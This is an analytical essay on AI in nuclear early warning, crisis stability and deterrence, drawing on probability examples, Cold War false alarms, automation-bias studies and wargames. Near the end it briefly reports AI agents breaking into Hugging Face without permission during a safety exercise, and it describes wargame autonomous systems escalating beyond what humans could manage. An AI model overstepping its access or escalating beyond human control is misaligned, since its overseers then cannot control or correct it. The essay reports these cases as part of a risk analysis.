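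Jessica Cox, who worked on nuclear policy at NATO, and the political scientist Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability by giving leaders a fuller picture of events and more time to act. Early-warning satellites look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars track objects once they rise above the horizon. Analysts then decide whether the signals come from an attack, a test, a satellite launch or something harmless. A program trained on many past launches might sort these signals faster and with fewer mistakes, and could compare them with other intelligence, such as whether the enemy's submarines have left port.

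A land-based missile is in flight for 30 minutes. If a machine cuts the time analysts need to confirm the launch from eight minutes to three, leaders have five more minutes to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning might give leaders more time. They lose this gain if they respond five minutes sooner.

Detecting more attacks would also help, mostly by discouraging an enemy before a war begins, since one that expects to be detected has less hope of surprise. The optimists' most ambitious claim is that AI could help leaders see when an adversary is acting out of fear.

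### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one. Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of the 100 expected attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

Now suppose a better machine cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01% a day. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for the same 99 real ones. Only about 9% of alarms would be real, so an officer who hears one should still consider it very likely false.

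In this example, missed attacks are a much smaller problem than false alarms. The original system raises a false alarm about once every 2.7 years but would miss an attack only about once in 27,000 years.

The figures depend heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. In a crisis so severe that the chance of attack that day was 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91% of the time, even though the sensors would be no more accurate than before. A leader who wrongly believed the crisis was this severe would trust a false alarm far too much.

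An alarm can start a war only if somebody believes it. If officers wrongly accept 10% of the original system's 0.365 false alarms a year, the yearly risk of acting on one is about 3.65%. The new machine produces a tenth as many false alarms, but if officers stop checking because it is so accurate, they accept all of them and the risk is still about 3.65%.

| Daily false-alarm rate | Share of false alarms that officers accept | Yearly risk of acting on a false alarm |
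|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3.65% |
| 0.01% | 10% | about 0.37% |
| 0.01% | 30% | about 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 100% | about 3.65% |

*Illustrative figures. The improvement is lost entirely only if acceptance rises tenfold.*

Acceptance probably rises as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. But that finding gives no reason to expect a tenfold rise in acceptance, so a better machine would probably still reduce the risk, though by less than it would if acceptance stayed the same. Officers would also have little experience of the machine failing, because at the lower rate a false alarm comes about once in 27 years, and an officer could serve a whole career without seeing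 one.

### What a better machine would have changed

On 5 October 1960 a new American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported the moon rising over Norway as a large Soviet missile attack. The computer reportedly put the certainty at 99.9%. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, deputy commander of the joint American and Canadian air defence command, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York at a United Nations meeting, which made an attack very unlikely.

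A better machine would have prevented the alarm at Thule, and it would have needed only a simple rule to reject late radar echoes. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile within range takes a small fraction of a second. Nobody had included such a rule because nobody had thought of the moon. A modern system could also take account of Khrushchev's whereabouts, but only if somebody had thought to include them.

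The Soviet alarm of 1983 is harder to judge. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for signs of an American launch on 26 September when they warned of one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

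In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. The system had been in full service for only about a year, and its designers had not foreseen the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the error. A learning program would probably have made the same mistake unless its training data included similar reflections.

Petrov considered more than the satellite data. He thought an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. If Korobushin was right that American forces practised limited nuclear strikes, Petrov's first reason was weaker than it looks. If Washington had launched such a strike, the same reasoning could have led him to dismiss it.

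Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses Petrov, the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a NATO exercise held later in 1983, to argue that humans facing nuclear war have shown better sense than the doctrine of their day, and that a machine might not. The article adds that it would be imprudent to rely on human restraint every time. That caution is well founded. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter pilot acting on orders shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. And every close call so far has ended without nuclear war, so historians can't use these cases to estimate how often a human in Petrov's position would get it wrong.

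VRYAN, the KGB program that was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first, failed in a different way. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its makers considered 60% safe and 40% the danger line. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%.

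The KGB asked its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, such as lights burning late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of these officers did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

More computing power would not have solved this problem, and might have made it worse by finding more patterns in the same selective evidence. The KGB could have used a better program to look for evidence that the United States was *not* preparing to attack, but an organisation so sure of the danger was unlikely to do so.

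VRYAN's errors could also have led leaders to misjudge alarms from the rest of the warning system. In the example above, suppose a forecast put the day's chance of attack at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 100,000. A leader who believed the forecast would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true figure was 1%, and improving the satellites would not correct the forecast.

### Seeing the adversary's fears

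Soviet and American leaders might have been less afraid if they had understood how their own actions looked to the other side. Measures that one state takes for its own safety can make another feel less safe and respond in kind, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI could help leaders recognise it. In a brief published in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, they use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a leader's openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognition that the leader's own actions may have caused it.

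Holmes and Wheeler propose that AI could search large amounts of historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and they test the idea in thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer. Advice unaffected by anger or fear might give some help to a leader who feels either. But they want AI to complement human judgement, not replace it. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a short summary of their paper, gives as one reason that AI cannot experience fear or trust. Holmes and Wheeler also worry that leaders who rely on data may neglect the personal contact through which adversaries learn to trust each other.

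The Cuban missile crisis gives the idea some support. In October 1962, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, advised President Kennedy that Khrushchev might withdraw the missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from an invasion. This was an example of security dilemma sensibility, and it helped Kennedy find a way to end the crisis. A system trained on Khrushchev's speeches and past behaviour might have made the same suggestion to a president without such an adviser.

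The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for their short-range weapons, and no analysis of American intelligence files would have reliably revealed this. A machine might have correctly identified Khrushchev's motives and still badly underestimated the danger of invading.

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. During the November 1983 exercise, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The advisory board took the scare very seriously in its 1990 report, but the historian Simon Miles has since argued that the danger was much smaller.

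NATO ran the exercise every year, so a program that compared it with earlier ones might have reassured the Soviet side. But the 1983 version also had new features, reportedly including new message formats. A program built to detect anomalies would have flagged these, and someone would still have had to decide whether they meant war.

On the American side, having less information may have helped. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising NATO's own. He later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised had he known then what he learned afterwards. If a machine had shown him the full extent of the Soviet preparations but not the fear behind them, he might have recommended an alert, which Moscow would have taken as confirmation of that fear. Holmes and Wheeler's proposal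 is meant to explain such preparations, but that is harder for a machine than detecting aircraft on a runway.

### How people use a machine's advice

Researchers can more easily test whether people would use such advice well. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

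Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with the aircraft partly hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. Respondents could then keep or change their answer.

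Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single index of AI background. Other things equal, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

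The result fits the expected curve, but the differences are modest and Horowitz and Kahn did not assign respondents' backgrounds at random. Changing an answer was also not always an error, because the advice was sometimes correct. In the practice rounds, the average respondent identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone that unsure loses little by taking advice, even from a machine that is often wrong.

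Some other results are more encouraging. People who did better in practice were generally less likely to change their answers. Among people with low confidence in their ability, those with more background in AI made better use of an algorithm's advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

If the curve is real, a short introduction to AI might make sceptical officers overconfident. Officers would need enough training to learn when their particular system fails, including practice with high-confidence warnings that turn out to be wrong.

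In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When only the rounds with wrong advice were counted, and after adjusting for other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

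The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the matched members of the public. If warning officers could similarly become half as likely to accept a false alarm, the yearly risk would fall by as much as it would from halving the false-alarm rate.

It is less clear that training caused the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and they did much better in the practice rounds. They also took the test three years after the comparison group, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have learned something about AI, been more careful in general, or taken a military exercise more seriously. Kahn and colleagues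 acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates people's distrust of the machine because, judging by the number of rounds counted, it seems to include people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it.

Accidents have happened both when crews trusted automated systems and when they overruled them. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after an automated identification failed and crews followed an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information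 under extreme stress. Training people simply to distrust machines would therefore be a mistake.

A nuclear warning differs from all these cases because the officers have minutes rather than seconds and can telephone another station. They also know that almost every alarm is false, whereas an aircraft in the experiment might well be an enemy. Both differences should make them more sceptical than the respondents were, although fear and the presence of senior officers could have the opposite effect.

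### Training and testing without attacks

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, and the only nuclear attacks were the two that American bombers carried out in 1945. Lin points out that machine learning needs large amounts of data, and Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of data might misread the signals of a nuclear crisis.

AI is most likely to help with detecting launches and least likely to help with judging why an adversary is doing something, because there is far more data on launches. States have carried out thousands of missile tests and space launches, so a program can learn what a rocket's exhaust looks like from orbit. But it has no examples of a large attack, and only a handful of crises from which to learn how a frightened nuclear power behaves.

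The shortage makes testing even harder than training. To be 95% confident that a system raises false alarms on fewer than 0.01% of days, its owner would have to run it for about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. To be equally confident that it detects at least 99% of attacks, the owner would have to see it detect about 300 in a row.

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in another brief in Erskine's collection, advises governments not to replace humans with machines unless the machines are more accurate. A government might never have the evidence to show this for nuclear warning. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), warns against overconfidence in launch-detection systems trained on insufficient data. He argues for calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its performance justifies. This advice is good but difficult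 to follow when nobody has seen the system perform in a real crisis.

Defenders of AI warning can answer that simulation will fill part of the gap. Engineers understand the physics of rocket exhausts and radar echoes well enough to generate thousands of artificial attacks, varying the weather, number of missiles and sensor faults, so they could test a system against far more cases than history provides. But the simulated attacks include only what engineers have thought of, and the engineers at Thule had not anticipated radar echoes from the moon. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* states that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and describes exercises and war games as crucial but insufficient.

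Independent sensors are a better solution. Suppose a second warning system works on a different physical principle but has the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate as the first, and officers take an alarm seriously only if both systems raise it. If the systems' errors are unrelated, both will raise a false alarm on about one day in a million, and a joint alarm will be real about 91% of the time. The drawback is that about 2% of attacks will not trigger both systems.

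This improvement is much larger than the one from the tenfold better machine, but it depends on the two systems' errors being unrelated. If one in a hundred of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, a joint alarm will be real only about 47% of the time. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks could easily share such a weakness, even if one reads satellite data and the other radar.

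A false alarm in the United States on 9 November 1979 shows that machines can both mislead operators and help them correct the mistake. Data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live warning system and appeared on operators' screens as a real attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. They could use these sensors to correct the mistake because the simulation had not affected them.

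### Limiting what a warning can lead to

The political scientist Benjamin Zala would accept AI in early warning but limit how governments use the resulting data. In his brief in Erskine's collection, he prioritises using the data to calculate evasive manoeuvres during an attack and to spot anomalies when verifying arms control agreements. This clearly implies that a government should not launch nuclear weapons based on an AI-assisted warning.

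The reason is that acting on a false alarm does far more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose that moving mobile missiles to safety does 1 unit of harm, and prevents 1,000 if the attack is real. The move is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.1%, so even an alarm that is real only 1% of the time justifies it. Now suppose that launching before the enemy's missiles land prevents 100 units of harm if the attack is real, because the missiles would otherwise be lost, but does 1,000 if it is not. The government would need to be about 91% sure before launching, but an alarm from the tenfold better machine would be real only 9% of the time.

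Zala's limit therefore suits a warning system that is useful but often wrong. However, an adversary could mistake the movement of missiles for preparation to attack. A government that moved its forces at every alarm might avoid an accidental launch of its own but still frighten the adversary into launching. The limit is also of little use to a state that relies on missiles in silos and fears losing them, because those missiles cannot move.

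It would also be hard to restrict the data to its permitted uses. A president who learns that an AI warning caused the mobile missiles to disperse will probably consider that warning when deciding whether to launch. A rule could require separate confirmation from sensors that do not rely on AI, which would at least give officers other evidence to check. A human veto over the launch is another safeguard, though its value depends on how freely the human can use it.

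Zala would extend the same caution to allies without nuclear weapons, since their intelligence may feed into a nuclear state's warnings, and to non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear forces, such as precision missiles and anti-satellite weapons. He also sees a use for AI that does not depend on recognising an attack. Better detection of anomalies could give a state more confidence that its retaliatory forces are safe, making its government more able to wait when an alarm sounds. But according to the World Economic Forum article, AI combined with drones, satellites and other sensors could also help states find and threaten each other's nuclear forces. A government that feared this would have less reason to wait, however good its warning system was.

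## Whether automation on both sides makes crises less stable

A government that fears losing its retaliatory forces has a reason to strike first, and the danger is greater when its enemy has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of the same fear.

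### How one side's fear becomes the other's

In the earlier example, a state would lose 100 if it were struck first and 60 if it struck first, so it should strike only if it is more than 60% sure of an attack. AI could lower this threshold to 30% by helping the state find and destroy the enemy's missiles, or raise it to 95% by helping the enemy hide them.

A state's estimate of the chance of attack depends partly on what it thinks the other side's threshold is. Suppose states A and B both have a threshold of 60%. In a crisis, each thinks there is a 35% chance that the other will attack out of aggression or because of a false alarm, so both wait. Then B comes to suspect that A has secretly acquired AI tracking, which would have cut A's threshold to 30%. If the suspicion is right, A's 35% estimate is already high enough for it to strike. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that the suspicion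 is right, its estimate of the chance of attack rises from 35% to 67.5% (35% plus half of the remaining 65%). That is above B's threshold, so B does better to strike first, even though neither side has moved a missile.

A may have no such system. But if A works out what B suspects, it should expect an attack, and so it also has a reason to strike first.

B can avoid this by protecting its own forces. If enough of B's missiles would survive to keep A's loss from striking first at 95, a 35% chance that B will attack will not lead A to strike, however good its tracking is. B then has no added reason to fear a first strike and can wait too, which leaves A with less to fear as well.

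### Finding missiles and hiding them

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how AI could make forces easier to find. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods, while algorithms combined the drones' pictures with other intelligence almost as fast as it arrived. Seabed sensors could detect submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Office of Naval Research ran a project called Task Force Ocean to collect ocean data and train programs to track better than people do. A navy might want these tools for ordinary tactical reasons, but they could still make a rival doubt that its own submarines are safe.

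A disarming strike would need almost perfect tracking. If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten missile submarines, it would have only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten. At 99% each, the chance would rise to about 90%. A single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Small nuclear powers have much less margin. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker with a 90% chance of finding and destroying it would have roughly a 90% chance of disarming Britain.

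A state hiding its missiles could also use AI, for example to plan decoys and false radio traffic. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". If Geist is right, missiles could become harder to find even as sensors multiply, and nuclear deterrence would hold.

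It is too early to know which effect will be larger, but fear of the technology could do damage before it works. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on experts convened by RAND, an American research institute, who worried that AI analysis and large amounts of new sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. In the example, B's suspicion was enough, and A could hardly have disproved it. A government that suspects its forces are vulnerable might build more missiles, which feeds an arms race, or plan to launch on warning, which makes every false alarm more dangerous.

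### Fast systems that answer each other

Speed can be dangerous even when neither side would gain by striking first. Suppose two states let machines automatically take steps short of a strike, such as jamming signals, breaking into networks or moving drones. Each machine responds to the other's last step with one that is 20% stronger. If each response takes ten seconds, thirty responses take five minutes, and the last step is about 237 times as strong as the first. Officials who needed an hour for each response would take thirty hours to reach the same level, and would have thirty chances to stop.

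The exchange escalates because each machine answers with a step 20% stronger than the last. The machines' speed only determines whether anyone has time to notice the escalation. If both answered with steps 20% weaker, the exchange would die out, and faster machines would end it sooner. The exchange can slowly fade even if only one side answers with weaker steps. If A answers at 120% and B at 80%, for example, each pair of answers multiplies the strength by 0.96.

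Crises can also become dangerously rushed without machines. In July 1914 armies took weeks to mobilise, but German planners counted on defeating France before Russia was ready. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, Germany had a reason to act at once, and it declared war on Russia two days later. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered compared with what the leaders wanted. Germany hurried because it feared losing an advantage by waiting, and a similar fear could lead a government to hand decisions to a machine.

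### The flash crash of 2010

Writers on military AI often illustrate the danger of speed with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when, in one afternoon, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close and then recovered most of the loss. According to the official report by the two American market regulators, a large fund was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the futures and quickly resold them to each other, which increased the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

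An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Economists have disputed how much the fund's program contributed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to "spoofing", placing orders he intended to cancel. American prosecutors said his spoofing had helped destabilise the market that day.

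The crash shows that automated systems can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, even when each follows its owner's instructions. Testing each program alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Sarao's case shows that an outsider can also deliberately feed such systems false signals.

But the crash is poor evidence that a nuclear war could start in the same way. The trading programs had authority to buy and sell, whereas no state is known to have given a machine authority to choose a nuclear attack. The programs also traded many times a second, while dispersing missiles or loading bombers takes hours. The comparison therefore exaggerates how easily leaders could lose control of a nuclear crisis. It also understates how hard it would be to repair the damage, because the exchange could stop everyone at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, and no authority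 could do the same for two states at war.

It fits cyber operations and drone warfare much better, and these could still lead indirectly to nuclear use. Horowitz points out that a government might fear losing a fast conventional war before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or allow subordinates to fire. Leaders in a hurry are also more likely to rely on intuition than on deliberation. This route to nuclear use seems more plausible than two machines exchanging nuclear strikes, because at each step a human makes a choice that looks sensible at the time.

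### Machines that wait

Engineers can program a machine to delay its response as easily as to respond quickly. By one account, Perimeter waited at least 15 minutes, while a five-second pause was enough at the futures exchange. A machine also doesn't fear looking weak or need to avenge an insult, so its designers could program it to answer each of an adversary's steps with a weaker one.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that because wars are rare, a well-designed program trained on past events would normally treat a rival's extra surveillance flights as routine and not as a prelude to war. Its designers could override this tendency by telling the program to assume that a crisis is severe.

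Delaying an automated response is riskier for some states than for others. A missile-defence system that waits five minutes may be too late to intercept anything. A state whose missiles would survive an attack can set a long delay on its automated systems, but a state that expects to lose its missiles will want a short delay and may shorten it further as a crisis gets worse. In both cases, the rival cannot see how long the delay is.

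A cautious rule also depends on the machine correctly estimating the strength of the other side's actions. If both machines overestimate each step by 50%, a rule to respond at 80% of the other side's strength produces responses at 120%, and the exchange escalates just as it did before.

### RAND's wargame

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to look for this kind of escalation in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted as governments or forces in an imagined conventional crisis, and the game did not test nuclear decisions. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at the same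 speed.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines had escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is a milder version of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, and it has the same drawback, since a player who gives its systems more autonomy to look determined also gives up time to reconsider.

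The fighting escalated until it killed people, and Wong said that "it was a different game after that". The designers had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying they might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran could attack the drone fairly safely, which is bad for deterrence, but the lack of a crew also made it easier for Washington not to retaliate.

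RAND concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. RAND presents this as an implication of the study, not as something the game measured. It is plausible, because governments often keep offers to step back vague so that they can deny having made them.

RAND calls the work exploratory, and one game can show only that a sequence of events is possible. The machines in the game behaved as its designers thought such machines would. To find out whether automation caused the escalation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without automation. An article in War on the Rocks from September 2026 calls for more wargames of this kind, run like scientific experiments and in large enough numbers to test a hypothesis.

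CSIS's 2023 experiment came closer to this standard. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, acted as a nuclear state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival used. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

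The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and in each group over 60% of players combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS overstates this result in saying that it runs contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, so it could not show what the AI itself would do. The organisers had also scripted the rival's moves, so no machine on one side responded to a machine on the other. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25% against 75%.

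The discussions among the players, who were experienced officials, are more informative. Those who knew about the rival's AI thought it essential to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, even though they recognised that the rival's automated warning systems might be unable to tell whether the move was a show of resolve or deliberate escalation.

### Different ideas of deterrence

Each side is more likely to misread the other if they mean different things by deterrence, and Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West do. In Western thinking, a state deters by threatening to respond, and then holds back unless the adversary acts. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers nuclear, conventional, diplomatic or informational steps that a state takes in advance, in peace as well as war, to hold an opponent back.

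Russian doctrine also values uncertainty. Under a 2024 policy statement, Russia aims to keep the adversary unsure of the "scale, time and place" of its response, while Western governments generally prefer clear signals. Russian military writers have long been interested in reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that his own reasoning leads him to the choice Russia wants.

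Zatsepina fears that AI built on one idea of deterrence will misinterpret behaviour based on the other. Suppose, for example, that the designers of a Western warning program assume that states disperse their missiles and jam radio signals before 80% of attacks, but in only 5% of crises that end peacefully. If the chance of an attack was 3% before Russia took these steps, the program's estimate will rise to about 33%. But if Russia also takes them in half of the crises that end peacefully, to restrain its opponent, the correct figure is about 5%. In the earlier example, a state with good tracking would strike if the chance of an attack were 33%, but wait if it were 5%.

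Reflexive control could make this worse. If Russian planners learned which signs a Western program monitors, they might produce those signs to make Western leaders cautious. But the program might then report an imminent attack, which could make the leaders desperate rather than cautious.

Zatsepina bases this conceptual argument on Russian doctrine, official speeches and other scholars' work, not on evidence that Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. Her quotations show what some Russian officials want. In 2021, for instance, experts at a Defence Ministry research centre called for AI to analyse the political and military situation for decisions about nuclear forces, but to leave the final decision to officials.

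Human analysts make the same mistake without AI. Zatsepina cites work on Western "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Russian strategists think as Western ones do. The former Soviet planners interviewed after the Cold War described similar errors on both sides. Zatsepina argues that a machine would add to the problem because its recommendation may look more objective than a colleague's opinion, leaders may have less time to question it, and nobody may be able to explain how the machine produced it.

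All this could happen, but a machine's assumptions are in some ways easier to correct than an analyst's. A program could calculate the chance of attack twice, once on Western assumptions and once on Russian ones, and show a leader both results, 33% and 5%. He could then see how much the estimate depended on assumptions about Russia's behaviour in peaceful crises. Zatsepina thinks the helpful uses of AI need transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which are scarce. Her point is strong for systems that rivals would have to share, but a government could build this double check without Moscow's help. Its officials might not think to do so, however, because people who mirror-image usually don't know they are doing it.

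### How much AI changes

Lonergan thinks there is a lot of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence, especially among technologists. One of her examples is the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a great power's progress toward superintelligent AI could tempt a rival into a disarming preventive strike. She compares AI to electricity, which is useful in many other technologies, rather than to nuclear weapons. A program that sorts satellite pictures and one that steers a drone will affect deterrence differently, so a general verdict on "military AI" means little.

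She also finds that the same feature of AI can both help and harm deterrence. Autonomy may make a threat more believable, but if the owner cannot easily recall the machine, the target has less reason to believe that complying will keep it safe. Speed has a similar drawback, because punishment may arrive too fast for anyone to stop it. Better information about an adversary's forces and intentions should strengthen deterrence if the data are sound.

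Lonergan argues that AI's effect on deterrence is unlikely to be uniform, but she does not say that AI will leave deterrence unchanged. Her essay clarifies the question but offers no new evidence, and she deliberately limited it to technology that existed in November 2025.

Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, gives the sceptics some support. It found that individual technologies typically contribute to failures of deterrence but are not the main cause, and that small improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive. But it found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate the classic causes of failure. The most worrying crisis would combine several such problems. A state with few missiles would fear that its enemy could find them, have little time to decide, and receive a machine's mistaken report that an attack was likely. AI should matter much less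 between two states that have secure submarines and authorise no machine to escalate.

### Confidence-building measures

Rivals who want to avoid an unintended war can agree on confidence-building measures, such as giving notice of missile tests or setting up hotlines. These measures do not limit weapons the way arms control does. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other's ships and that their navies would meet every year to discuss incidents.

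Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander who organised a wargame covered by Breaking Defense (2024), argues that the existing rules are inadequate for uncrewed craft. Some require precautions that such craft cannot take, such as keeping human lookouts on duty, while others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

Measures like these do little about first-strike incentives, because they don't make either side's missiles harder to find. A telephone call is also too slow to interrupt machines that react to each other every ten seconds. But rules agreed in advance can work at that speed if both sides write them into their software. If both navies programmed their drones to stay a kilometre from each other's ships, they could treat an approach to 900 metres as a fault or a deliberate act, and would have no reason for alarm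 at one to 1,100 metres.

A government can take some useful steps without its rival's agreement. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, recommends keeping launch commands physically disconnected from early-warning systems. This benefits a government whatever its rival does. She also wants to ban cyberattacks on NC3 systems and crisis communications, but a ban would require the rival's cooperation and would be hard to verify.

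One of the simplest ways automation could calm a crisis is by matching detected launches to advance notices. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket rising from the coast of Norway, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. Software could in principle have matched the rocket to the notice at once.

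### The American–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI", the term in the Chinese statement.

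According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo expects that one reason for a call on the channel would be an autonomous agent getting into the other country's computer systems without permission. A similar break-in had already happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If agents did the same to a military network in a crisis, the victim could easily mistake it for the first move of an attack.

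A call claiming that an attack was an accident should reassure the victim only if the caller would be less likely to make that claim after a deliberate attack. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese military network, and Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that Washington sent it. If Washington would report 90% of real accidents but claim an accident after only half of its deliberate attacks, the call should lower Beijing's estimate to about 27%. If Washington would claim an accident after every deliberate attack, the call should raise the estimate slightly, to about 43%. To be believed, the caller needs to offer something that a real attacker would rather withhold, such as the agent's records or a way to shut it down. But those may reveal how the system works, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

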